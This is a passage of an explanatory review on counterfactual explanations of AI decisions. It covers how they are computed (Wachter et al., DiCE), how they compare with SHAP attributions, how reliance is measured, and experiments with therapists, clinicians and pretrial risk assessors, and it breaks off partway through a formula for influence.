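# Counterfactual explanations of AI decisions: effects on reliance and bias

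## What counterfactual explanations are and how their effects are measured

A counterfactual explanation states how the inputs to an AI system would have had to differ for the system to give a different output. For example, when a bank's software rejects a loan application, the explanation might tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had owed 2,000 less. Such explanations have become very popular in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of opaque models understandable to people. In *Imaginative Thought*, the cognitive psychologist Byrne (2026) puts the number of distinct algorithms for generating them at several hundred.

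There is less evidence on how these explanations affect their readers, and it conflicts. Experimenters have tested whether counterfactual explanations lead people to follow an AI's advice more, less or more wisely, and whether the explanations pass on the AI's biases or counteract them. The results are hard to interpret without some background, because researchers use both "counterfactual" and "reliance" to mean several different things.

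Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the idea its current form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They were examining whether the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to an explanation of automated decisions. They read the regulation as creating no legally binding right to one, and companies have reasons, such as trade secrets, to keep the workings of their models secret. So they proposed a kind of explanation that doesn't reveal those workings. It takes roughly this form: the system gave score *p* because certain variables had certain values; if those variables had taken certain other values and the rest had stayed the same, it would have given score *p′*.

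"With the rest unchanged" is a strong simplification, because it treats each input as if it could change independently. In practice, a higher income may come with a new job and a new address. Wachter and colleagues knowingly accepted this simplification because accurate causal models are hard to build and even harder to explain to a layperson. It also suits one use of counterfactuals, which is helping people find errors in their own files, since a single figure can be wrong while everything else is correct.

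### Searching for the nearest different case

Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual by holding a model's weights fixed and adjusting the data. This reverses the process of training, in which engineers adjust the weights until the model's outputs fit a fixed set of data.

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\big(f_w(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x_i, x')$$

Here $x_i$ is the original input, such as one applicant's file, and $x'$ is an altered version of it. $f_w(x')$ is the model's output for the altered file, with the weights $w$ held fixed, and $y'$ is the target output. The squared term measures the gap between these two outputs, and $d(x_i, x')$ is the distance between the altered file and the original. The two terms conflict because the distance is smallest when the file is unchanged. The multiplier $\lambda$ controls the balance between them. The software solves for $x'$, raises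 $\lambda$, and solves again until the output is close enough to the target.

For example, suppose a lender computes a score of 2 × income − 3 × debt, with both amounts in tens of thousands, and approves anyone who scores at least 4. An applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 2 scores 8 − 6 = 2, so the lender refuses her. Suppose also that the search may change only her debt, and that distance is the size of the change. With $\lambda = 1$, the best altered file has a debt about 0.61 lower and a score of 3.83. With $\lambda = 10$, the score is 3.98. As $\lambda$ grows further, the debt approaches 1.33 and the score approaches 4. The applicant would read that she would have got the loan with a debt of about 13,300 instead of 20,000.

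She could also have been told that an income of 50,000 would have sufficed, since 10 − 6 is also 4, or an income of 44,000 with a debt of 16,000 (8.8 − 4.8). Infinitely many combinations satisfy 2 × income − 3 × debt = 4, and each gives a true counterfactual. Someone has to choose which to show, and much of that choice is made implicitly by choosing a distance function.

Ordinary straight-line distance leads to a small change in both amounts, to an income of 4.31 and a debt of 1.54. Adding up the absolute changes instead (the L1 or Manhattan distance) tends to produce solutions that move one variable and leave the others alone. In this case it is the debt that moves, because a unit of debt shifts the score by 3 and a unit of income only by 2. Wachter and colleagues suggest a weighted version of this distance as a sensible first choice:

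$$d(x_i, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_{i,k} - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, which measures how far people in the dataset typically are from the middle value. A change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. If incomes in the lender's data vary more than 1.5 times as much as debts do, raising income becomes the smaller change, and the explanation switches from debt to income even though the applicant, the model and the refusal are the same.

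The same thing happened with real data. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their race and their scores on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They asked what would have to change for a student's prediction to equal the average. For one student with a grade average of 3.1 and a test score of 39, squared straight-line distance on the raw numbers gave a counterfactual with a grade average of 1.5 and a test score of 38.4. The weighted L1 distance gave one with the same grade average of 3.1 and a test score of 34. In later work, such as *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026), proximity means that the change is small, and sparsity means that it affects few features.

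One way to deal with the abundance is to show several counterfactuals at once. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built DiCE, a software library that generates several different counterfactuals for one decision. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) sets out its objective. For an input $x$ and a desired output $y$, DiCE looks for the set $c_1, \dots, c_k$ that minimises

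$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{yloss}(f(c_i), y) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(c_i, x) - \lambda_2\,\mathrm{diversity}(c_1, \dots, c_k)$$

The first two terms are again the prediction gap and the distance, averaged over the set. The third term lowers the total when the counterfactuals differ from one another, so the refused applicant might get one about income, one about debt and one that combines the two.

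Whoever configures the software sets the weights for closeness and diversity, and so influences whether a loan officer reads about debt or about income. If the explanation then changes the officer's decision, part of the effect is due to the configuration. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) gives default weights of 0.5 for closeness and 1.0 for diversity. With those defaults, all the counterfactuals for a German credit dataset changed the output, but for a hospital triage dataset the average share that did so fell as low as 68 per cent.

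### Feature attributions

The main alternative to counterfactual explanations is feature attribution, which lists how much each input raised or lowered the AI's output. SHAP, a common method, uses the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. In SHAP, the players are the input features, and the winnings are the difference between the output for a given person and a baseline output. *The CLEAR Project*, a slide presentation that promotes a competing method, argues that SHAP often uses the wrong baseline.

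Under the lender's formula, an average applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 1 scores 7. The refused applicant scores 2, which is 5 points lower. Her income is 1 below the average and contributes −2, while her debt is 1 above it and contributes −3. The same example illustrates the complaint about baselines, because a different baseline changes these contributions. If the baseline is instead a successful applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1, who scores 5, the refused applicant's income contributes nothing and her debt accounts for the whole difference of −3.

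The attribution shows a loan officer that debt weighed most heavily against the applicant, but not how much less debt would have been enough for approval. The counterfactual does show how large a change would have been enough, which also indicates how close the applicant was to approval. But it gives no information about the features it leaves unchanged. An officer who reads only that an income of 50,000 would have been enough may well conclude that debt was unimportant, even though each unit of debt counts for more than a unit of income.

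### Direction, and the fairness test

Counterfactuals can also be upward, describing a better outcome than the actual one, or downward, describing a worse one. The refused applicant received an upward counterfactual. Another applicant, with an income of 6 and a debt of 2, scores 6 and gets his loan. If he reads that the lender would have refused him if his debt had been above 26,700, he has received a downward counterfactual.

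In *For Better or Worse*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) used an online game with 161 participants to test whether the direction of a counterfactual matters. Players fed a pack of aliens combinations of five plants and had to find out which diet made the pack grow. After every second round, each group saw either a similar diet that would have done better (an upward counterfactual), a similar diet that would have done worse (a downward one), one of each, or no explanation. Players who received upward counterfactuals did best in the game and afterwards knew more about which plants mattered than players who had seen only downward ones. Kuhl and colleagues suspect that upward counterfactuals helped because they matched the players' task of improving their own result. That makes the finding hard to apply to people who judge someone else's case, such as a doctor reading a scan, because neither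 diagnosis is "better" until she knows which is correct.

Counterfactual explanations differ from counterfactual tests for discrimination, in which an auditor changes the gender or race in a person's file and checks whether the model's decision stays the same. Kusner and colleagues, whose work Wachter and colleagues discuss, define a decision as fair if it stays the same under such a change. The auditor chooses the change in advance and observes the decision, whereas producing a counterfactual explanation means choosing the decision in advance and searching for a change that would lead to it.

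A counterfactual explanation can miss bias that the fairness test would reveal. Suppose the lender also subtracts 1 point from members of some group. A member with an income of 4.5 and a debt of 1.5 scores 9 − 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, and the lender refuses him. The fairness test reveals the penalty, because the same file would score 4.5 and pass if he were outside the group. But the lender could also truthfully explain that he would have got the loan with an income of 47,500 (9.5 − 4.5 − 1 = 4), and that explanation gives no hint of the penalty.

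Wachter and colleagues conclude that, for the distance functions they use, a decision depended on race if the nearest counterfactual changes the person's race, but that race may still have mattered if it doesn't. In their law school model, with the weighted L1 distance, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, while those for white students left race unchanged. The researchers expected large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions would.

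### The person decided about and the person advised

Most theoretical work on counterfactual explanations focuses on the person affected by the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish two things that person may want. The first is recourse, or getting a different decision in the future. For example, a rejected job applicant learns that one more internship would have led to an interview, and looks for one. The second is to contest the decision already made and have it revoked. Huang and Grote are fairly pessimistic about contesting. They argue that counterfactuals are an inefficient tool for detecting faults in the data or the computation.

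The experiments on reliance and bias mostly study people who see an AI's recommendation and then decide, such as doctors, recruiters, loan officers or judges, rather than the people affected by the decision. These decision-makers need to know whether the recommendation is right, not what the applicant should change. A counterfactual can help them by showing that the recommendation depends on something it shouldn't, for instance if a treatment recommendation would flip with a trivial change in the patient's age. It can also mislead them by making a bad recommendation look reasoned. Huang and Grote's doubt applies to decision-makers too, because they also have to detect an error from a statement about a nearby case. They usually cannot check the explanation's faithfulness either, that is, whether it is true of how the AI reached its output.

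### Why counterfactuals seemed to suit human reasoning

Much of the optimism about the format came from psychology and philosophy. The computer scientist Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. He concluded that when people ask why an event P happened, they mean why P happened rather than some other event Q, even if they leave Q unsaid. Philosophers call Q the foil. A good answer needs to cite only what separates the two cases, which is easier to give and to understand than a full list of causes. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" instead of "spider", it is enough to point out that the animal has six legs.

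A counterfactual explanation fits a question of this kind only loosely, because Miller's foil is an alternative outcome, whereas a counterfactual in the causal sense concerns an alternative cause. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) warns that people often conflate the two, though it grants that the distinction blurs when there are only two possible outcomes. If the only alternative to refusing a loan is approving it, a loan officer can ignore the distinction and say that the debt made the difference. A doctor choosing among five diagnoses has to consider it, since a small change that turns the AI away from its first diagnosis may not lead to the one she had in mind.

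In *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Byrne (2019) drew on experiments on how people imagine alternatives to reality. She argued that some counterfactuals help more than others, and that the ones people create for themselves are a guide to the ones software should produce. People's "if only" thoughts tend to undo exceptional events rather than normal ones, and things within someone's control rather than things outside it. An algorithm that searches for the counterfactual closest to the original input does not favour these kinds of changes unless a designer builds that in.

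In her 2026 article, Byrne also describes how people process counterfactuals. Participants in an eye-tracking study listened to a sentence such as "if there had been roses, there would have been lilies". Within a few hundred milliseconds, their eyes were moving between a picture of both flowers and the same picture crossed out, as if they were keeping both the imagined situation and the real one in mind. Someone who thinks about an AI's recommendation this way might examine it more thoroughly than someone who reads only the reasons in its favour.

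She might also just find it more convincing. Miller pointed out that when an explanation is meant to build trust, persuading the reader can matter more than conveying the true cause.

### Measuring reliance

Reliance is the degree to which a person's decision follows the AI's advice, a behaviour that experimenters can observe. Trust is the person's stated attitude to the AI, which experimenters measure with questionnaires. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still seems the best option available. Over-reliance means accepting wrong AI advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right AI advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right advice and rejecting the wrong.

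When the decision is a number, researchers commonly compute the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Someone values a house at 300,000, sees an AI estimate of 400,000 and settles on 350,000. The weight of advice is the change in the person's estimate divided by the initial gap between that estimate and the advice, here 50,000 / 100,000 = 0.5. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. It also measures only how far people move toward the advice, which can make their estimate worse. If the house is really worth 320,000, this person's error grew from 20,000 to 30,000.

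For choices between categories, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios. Participants first decide alone, then see the advice, then decide again. Cases in which the first decision already matches the advice drop out, because nobody can tell there whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. For the rest:

$$\text{relative AI reliance (RAIR)} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switches to the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right}}$$

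$$\text{relative self-reliance (RSR)} = \frac{\text{cases where the person keeps the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong}}$$

Suppose a doctor judges 40 scans as healthy or diseased. She and the AI initially agree on 22, and they are right about 18 of those. She is wrong and the AI is right on 10 others. She switches to the AI's answer on 4 of these, so her relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 0.4, and the other 6 are under-reliance. She is right and the AI is wrong on the last 8. She keeps her answer on 6 of these, so her relative self-reliance (RSR) is 0.75, and the other 2 are over-reliance. She ends with 18 + 4 + 6 = 28 correct answers. If an explanation then persuades her to accept all the AI's answers, RAIR rises to 1 and RSR falls to 0, but she still has 18 + 10 = 28 correct answers. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would miss this change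 in reliance.

Schemmer and colleagues also set a stricter target, calling reliance appropriate only when the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. The doctor misses that target both times, because the AI alone also gets 28 scans right.

The two ratios can be calculated only if participants first make a decision without the AI. If they see the advice from the start, the experimenter can report how much right and wrong advice they accepted, but the count of accepted wrong advice includes mistakes they would have made without it.

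Other experiments use problems with no right answer. Byrne reports a series using the classic choice between two programmes against an epidemic, one with a certain result and one a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. Most people have a firm preference. When an AI recommended the opposite programme, only a fifth to a quarter of those with the typical preference switched. When it added a counterfactual about how earlier cases would have turned out under the other choice, between a third and nearly half switched, while a matching causal explanation had no such effect. The counterfactual clearly increased reliance, but because neither choice is correct, this design cannot show whether reliance became more appropriate.

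Trust questionnaires are cheaper than any of this, but they cannot stand in for it. In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of the selected reviews. One group also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI, which is a feature attribution. RAIR was 29.59 per cent without the highlighting and 38.87 per cent with it, a difference at the very edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). RSR hardly differed, at 71.87 and 69.45 per cent. Average trust, on a seven-point scale, was 4.45 without the highlighting and 4.4 with it. Judging by the questionnaire, one would have concluded that the explanations made no difference. (Among the earlier studies that Schemmer and colleagues tabulate, a single one, by Wang and Yin, tested counterfactuals, and it found no effect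 on appropriate reliance.)

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments with behavioural measures, explains why a trust score does not measure appropriate reliance. A person can trust a system highly without ever assessing its advice, or distrust it and still have to use it. A trust score is a single overall impression, while appropriate reliance depends on telling good advice from bad case by case.

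Even the behavioural measures don't show whom the mistakes affect, which matters for bias. The doctor's RSR is 0.75 whether her two over-reliant decisions concerned one man and one woman or two women. Experimenters who study biased AIs therefore compare decisions across groups and look for effects such as bias uptake, in which a person's own decisions shift towards the biased AI's preference.

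## Stroke rehabilitation: fewer wrong recommendations accepted

*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) tested whether counterfactual explanations make people less likely to accept wrong advice from an AI. Seven therapists, who averaged about 13 years in stroke rehabilitation, and ten students with no such experience watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They scored the movements from 0 to 2 on range of motion (how close the hand came to the mouth) and on compensation (whether the patient used joints that the movement doesn't need, for example by leaning the trunk).

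A neural network trained on recordings of 15 patients produced the AI's scores, so the experimenters did not script its mistakes. The correct answers came from an expert therapist who had scored the videos without seeing any AI output.

Every participant worked in two conditions, in random order. In one, the AI's score came with a feature attribution. SHAP identified the three most influential features, such as the largest shoulder angle, and a radar chart compared them on the patient's affected and unaffected sides. In the other, participants saw the same kind of chart plus written counterfactuals from DiCE. According to one, the AI's range-of-motion score would have dropped from 2 to 0 if the shoulder abduction value had been 0.65 and the elbow flexion value 0.19.

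Participants judged eight cases in each condition, first from the video alone and then after seeing the AI's score and the explanation. Lee and Chew chose the cases so that the AI was right in three and wrong in five.

### What the 21 per cent counts

Lee and Chew report in their abstract that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance on wrong outputs by 21 per cent. That figure is actually the net gain in right decisions, 29 out of 136 (17 people made eight decisions each per condition). With counterfactuals, people accepted fewer wrong outputs, but they also accepted fewer right ones, which offset part of the gain.

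| Change when counterfactuals were added | Therapists | Laypeople | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong outputs accepted | 11 of 35 | 28 of 50 | 39 of 85 |
| Fewer right outputs accepted | 6 of 21 | 4 of 30 | 10 of 51 |
| Net gain in right decisions | 5 of 56 | 24 of 80 | 29 of 136 |

The headline figure of 21 per cent understates the fall in over-reliance. Participants accepted 39 fewer of the 85 wrong outputs, a fall of 46 percentage points. But under-reliance rose by 10 of 51 cases, or 20 percentage points, which the headline figure does not show.

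The two groups also differed in how selective they became, which the total does not show. Among laypeople, acceptance fell by 56 points for wrong outputs and 13 for right ones, so they became much more selective. Among therapists, it fell by 31 points for wrong outputs and 29 for right ones, which is close to what one would expect if the counterfactuals had simply made them more sceptical of everything. This is strange, since therapists have the knowledge to tell a good score from a bad one, but it may well be noise. The seven therapists made only 21 decisions about right outputs per condition, and if two of those had gone the other way, the drop would have been 19 points instead of 29. Their net gain of five decisions reached only the 90 per cent significance level.

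### Why the AI's error rate matters

An AI that is wrong in five cases out of eight is worse than useless to most people, and scepticism towards it pays off. How much it would pay off with a better AI can be estimated from the same counts. Lee and Chew do not make this calculation, and it assumes that both rates would stay the same. If the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, then

$$\text{change in share of right decisions} = (1-a)\cdot\frac{39}{85} \;-\; a\cdot\frac{10}{51}$$

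The first term is the gain from rejecting more wrong outputs, and the second is the loss from rejecting more right ones. With $a = 0.375$, as in the experiment, the result is 0.287 − 0.074 = 0.213, which matches the earlier figure of 21 per cent. The gain shrinks to 13 points at $a = 0.5$ and disappears at about $a = 0.70$. With an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, the same shift in behaviour would produce a loss of 13 points.

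Lee and Chew's own network was probably above the break-even point. On patients left out of its training data, it averaged F1 scores of 0.93 for range of motion and 0.79 for compensation. (F1 combines the share of movements given a certain rating that deserved it with the share of movements deserving that rating that got it.) F1 is not the same as the share of right answers, but these values suggest that the network was right in well over 70 per cent of ordinary cases, at least for range of motion. A clinic that used it on every patient might therefore have lost accuracy by adding the counterfactuals.

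The break-even point of 70 per cent is rough. It is about 52 per cent for the therapists alone and 81 per cent for the laypeople alone. The rates would probably change too, because people who see an AI make fewer mistakes may have less reason to reject its advice. The calculation also weights both kinds of error equally, whereas a clinic might tolerate many needless rejections to avoid one harmful recommendation.

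Lee and Chew count every rejection of a wrong output as a right decision. But the scoring guide has three levels, so someone could reject a wrong score of 2 and choose 1 when the right answer was 0. If that happened often, the real gain was smaller and the break-even point lower.

### Performance, trust and time

Lee and Chew also compared each group's performance before and after it saw the AI's output. When the output was wrong, people performed worse after seeing it. Therapists lost 8.6 F1 points with feature attributions alone and 2.8 with counterfactuals added, and laypeople lost 18.0 and 14.0. Counterfactuals reduced the loss, but in these cases people would still have done better without the AI. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also found that clinicians' performance dropped substantially when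 an AI gave them incorrect recommendations.

The laypeople's results are hard to reconcile. They accepted 28 fewer of 50 wrong outputs, yet their performance loss shrank by only 4 points. Some people may have rejected a wrong output but chosen another wrong score, which could account for some of the gap. The different baselines may also contribute. The counts compare final decisions between the two conditions, while the performance losses compare each person's decisions before and after seeing the AI's output. If people's first answers already differed from the AI's more often in the counterfactual condition, the difference in counts would include rejections that the explanations didn't cause. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios avoid this problem because they include only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the advice. Lee and Chew collected the first answers needed for such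 ratios, but their headline result is based on final decisions.

Another result is consistent with people relying less on the AI when they saw counterfactuals. When the AI was wrong, feature attributions made participants agree with one another more, by 1.4 points among therapists and 8.0 among laypeople, while adding counterfactuals made them agree less, by 7.9 and 15.25 points. This matters for clinics that rely on second opinions, because a colleague misled by the same AI output is a poor check on the first opinion.

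Stated trust fell along with reliance. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated their trust in the system at about 74 on average with attributions alone and 45 with counterfactuals added. Lee and Chew point out that 45 is much closer to the AI's success rate of 37.5 per cent, and suggest that counterfactuals may help people estimate how accurate a model is.

This reading is doubtful. The questionnaire asked people whether they could trust the system's scores or analysis, not how often they thought it was right. Participants also found the counterfactual version less useful, more laborious and more frustrating, and any of these could lower a trust rating. The AI had the same low success rate in every case set, so an explanation that lowered trust in any AI, good or bad, would have seemed to improve calibration. To distinguish better calibration from a general loss of trust, an experimenter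 would also need to test an AI that was usually right and check that trust in it stayed high.

Decisions also took longer with counterfactuals, averaging 75 seconds compared with 57 with attributions alone. For therapists, the time rose from 49 to 70 seconds. Lee and Chew believe that counterfactuals make people think more analytically. The slower decisions are consistent with that, but people also need time to read the extra text. Opinions on the two versions split evenly. One therapist found the chart "faster to read and process information", while another used the counterfactuals to "confirm any doubt during the assessment".

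### What the design leaves open

Seventeen people and a single exercise are a small basis for any general claim. Each person made eight of the 136 decisions per condition, so the decisions are not independent observations, and one unusually sceptical participant could shift the totals noticeably.

The larger problem is that nobody saw counterfactuals without the feature attributions, or the AI's score without any explanation. The experiment therefore shows what happened when counterfactuals were added to a radar chart, not what they do alone. Perhaps the chart made wrong scores look convincing and the counterfactuals only undid that. If so, a clinic could get the same benefit, and save the 18 seconds, by removing the chart. Or perhaps any additional text would have made people hesitate. A condition with an equally long but uninformative text would have tested this.

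Both conditions also had safeguards against over-reliance. The interface hid the AI's score until participants had made their own assessment, and then took about a second to load it. Lee and Chew adopted these measures from research on cognitive forcing, which means designing an interface so that people have to think before they can accept advice. Since the safeguards were the same in both conditions, they cannot explain the difference between them. But much software shows its recommendation immediately, and counterfactuals could have a larger or smaller effect there, because users who have not yet formed an opinion have none to defend against the AI's score and may read the counterfactual differently.

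### What clinicians say about counterfactuals, and what they do

In more recent studies, larger groups of clinicians have been mostly lukewarm about counterfactual explanations. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians five synthetic patients whom a model had flagged as being at high risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. For each patient, the clinicians saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a rule ("if these conditions hold, the risk is high"). They rated whether each explanation had increased their trust in the model's prediction, on a scale from −2 to +2. The average ratings were 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules.

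All three types of explanation raised stated trust, and attributions raised it most. But of the 23 free comments on counterfactuals, 15 were negative, 4 were positive, and the rest were mixed. Still, of the 18 clinicians who wanted to see several types together, 15 included counterfactuals, the same number as included attributions.

The study has one behavioural measure. Before seeing any explanation, clinicians ranked the five features they thought most indicative of the patient's risk, and they could revise the ranking after each explanation. They changed 0.81 positions on average after an attribution and 0.54 after a counterfactual. This comparison favours attributions because they gave clinicians more features to react to. The attribution display contained the five highest-scoring features plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule, which made five to seven in total,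 while a counterfactual contained three to five.

A revised ranking also does not measure reliance. An expert had checked that all five patients looked high-risk, so there was no obviously wrong advice to reject. Brown and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize attributions, but their evidence concerns what clinicians value. In Lee and Chew's experiment, people accepted more errors with the version they trusted more. Attributions may still be the better choice for an accurate model if counterfactuals make clinicians doubt it needlessly, but a trust rating cannot show whether that is the case.

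Interviews give some idea of why clinicians hesitate. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals a prototype that warns of imminent heart failure decompensation, a sudden worsening of the condition. Twelve of them ranked the SHAP chart first. Seven complained that the counterfactuals took too long to read, and six misunderstood something about them or were unsure of their value. Some, for example, mistook the alternative scenarios for successive steps.

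Six of the 15 liked the counterfactuals as a source of ideas for treatment. This use is risky because a counterfactual describes which blood values would have lowered the model's risk score, and a drug that changes one of those values may not make the patient safer. Haas and colleagues therefore warn that such suggestions need to be constrained and interpreted carefully. Their results are only stated opinions, since nobody in the study made a decision about a patient.

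Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) report much more favourable findings in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies. They conclude that example-based explanations, among which they include counterfactuals, had the most consistently positive results. Their tables separate stated trust from effects on decisions and safety. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies directly tested safety, for instance by checking whether clinicians followed deliberately wrong outputs, and just two of those found an improvement.

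The evidence on counterfactuals in particular is more limited than the conclusion suggests. Ud Din and colleagues classify five of the 51 studies as counterfactual. In the strongest, Mertes and colleagues randomly assigned 118 people to see counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heatmap, and the counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and higher trust does not show that they accepted fewer errors. Another of the five, by Cabitza and colleagues, improved clinicians' accuracy and the calibration of their trust. It gave ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, which is useful but not a counterfactual explanation. It is also the only one of the five that the review lists as an explicit test of safety.

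Mertes and colleagues' participants trusted counterfactuals more than attributions, whereas the clinicians in the other studies trusted them less. The format may explain part of this difference. People can see the change in an altered image at a glance, but Lee and Chew's participants had to interpret decimals for joint angles, and Brown and colleagues' participants had to compare curves of vital signs over time. Whether the participants were clinicians could matter just as much, and no study here varied both factors.

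Two other experiments come closer to testing whether clinicians can use counterfactuals to tell right advice from wrong. In *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2022) studied 41 medical practitioners who regularly use decision-support software. According to YangLu's summary of the study's design, *Clinical decision support*, the practitioners approved or rejected prescriptions with right and wrong AI advice, and one condition had no explanations. Lee and Chew lacked that baseline, but the summary lists the trust measurement as self-reported. Naiseh and colleagues found that practitioners' views of how much an explanation helped them calibrate their trust varied with the type of explanation and with how well the interface suited their work.

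*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) describes a test in which only two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 AI predictions, half of them false positives. They saw each prediction once with heatmaps, a form of feature attribution, and once with a counterfactual, a short video in which the features behind the prediction gradually disappeared. Compared with the heatmaps, the counterfactuals raised confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 on a five-point scale (p = 0.01). Confidence in wrong predictions should have fallen, but it rose by 0.04, which was not statistically significant.

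The results were better for two of the six kinds of finding, atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) and masses. Counterfactuals raised confidence in correct predictions by 0.23 for atelectasis and 0.25 for masses, and lowered confidence in incorrect predictions by 0.03 for atelectasis and 0.15 for masses. The model sometimes misclassified a port, a medical device visible on the X-ray, as a mass. The video showed the port shrinking, so a radiologist could see at once that the prediction was based on the port. Most false positives were harder to spot, and the radiologists' confidence in them barely changed.

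## Pretrial risk scores: online participants and judges

The therapists in Lee and Chew's experiment could check the AI's score against the video. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial cannot check a risk score this way, because it predicts what the defendant will do later. Two research groups have added counterfactual explanations to pretrial risk scores and tested them, one with hundreds of online participants and the other with eight judges.

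Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, analysed the answers of 559 people in the United States recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant read the profiles of 30 real defendants and answered the question "How likely is this person to commit another crime before trial?" for each one on a scale from 0 to 10.

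The defendants came from court records that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016 as part of its investigation of COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their own model on these records. It used a defendant's age, number of prior convictions, juvenile felony charges, juvenile misdemeanour charges, type of offence, and whether the current charge was a felony or a misdemeanour. They left out race and gender because real risk tools normally do. But they included both in the profile shown to participants, since judges see them too, so participants could take race into account directly even though the model could not.

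The model did not predict reoffending very well, but it was about as good as the tools that courts use. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who didn't, it would assign the higher risk to the one who reoffended about 68 per cent of the time.

Ibrahim and colleagues assigned each participant to one of six conditions. A control group saw only the profiles, and a second group also saw the model's score, without an explanation. Two groups saw the score with three counterfactuals from DiCE, which could change any of the model's six inputs in the "diverse" version but only age, prior convictions and the degree of the charge in the "selective" version. The last two groups saw the score with a SHAP feature attribution, which listed either all the inputs that raised or lowered the risk, in order of importance, or only the most important one in each direction.

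If the model's score was above 5, the middle of the scale, participants read a counterfactual describing what would have made the defendant low-risk, and if it was 5 or less, they read what would have made him high-risk.

### Gain and influence

To measure accuracy, Ibrahim and colleagues treated each answer as a probability $f$ and compared it with the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the defendant reoffended and 0 if not. The prediction score is the average of $1-(f-o)^2$. An answer of 7 scores 0.91 if the defendant reoffended and 0.51 if he didn't. The gain then expresses how far a group got from the control group's accuracy towards the model's:

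$$\text{gain} = \frac{S_t - S_B}{S_R - S_B}$$

Here $S_t$ is the group's average prediction score, $S_B$ is the control group's and $S_R$ is the model's. A gain of 0 means seeing the model's score didn't help, and a gain of 1 means people did as well as the model.

| Shown with the profile | Prediction score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Score without explanation | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Score and diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
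| Score and selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Score and complete attribution | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Score and selective attribution | 0.75 | 0.47 |

All four groups with explanations did significantly better than the control group, but none did significantly better than the group that saw the bare score. Accuracy was slightly lower with counterfactuals than with the bare score, but Ibrahim and colleagues do not report that any explanation significantly reduced it. The model scored 0.80 and the table implies a control score of about 0.71. The gain is measured as a share of that 0.09 difference, so the drop in gain from 0.56 to 0.38 amounts to less than 0.02 in the prediction score.

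Someone who ignored the profiles and answered 5 every time would score exactly 0.75, because $(0.5-o)^2$ is 0.25 whatever the outcome. The control group scored lower than that, and the groups with counterfactuals scored about 0.75. The paper does not make this comparison.

The outcome data may explain part of this. Participants estimated the chance of a crime before trial, but the files released with *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* include a source file of two-year outcomes. More people reoffend within two years than before a trial held sooner. If estimates were scored against the two-year outcomes, those that answered the question as worded would have looked too low, and part of the gain in every group came from seeing what sort of numbers the model gave rather than from judging individual defendants better.

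The second measure, influence, concerns reliance rather than accuracy:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{p - b}{r - b}$$

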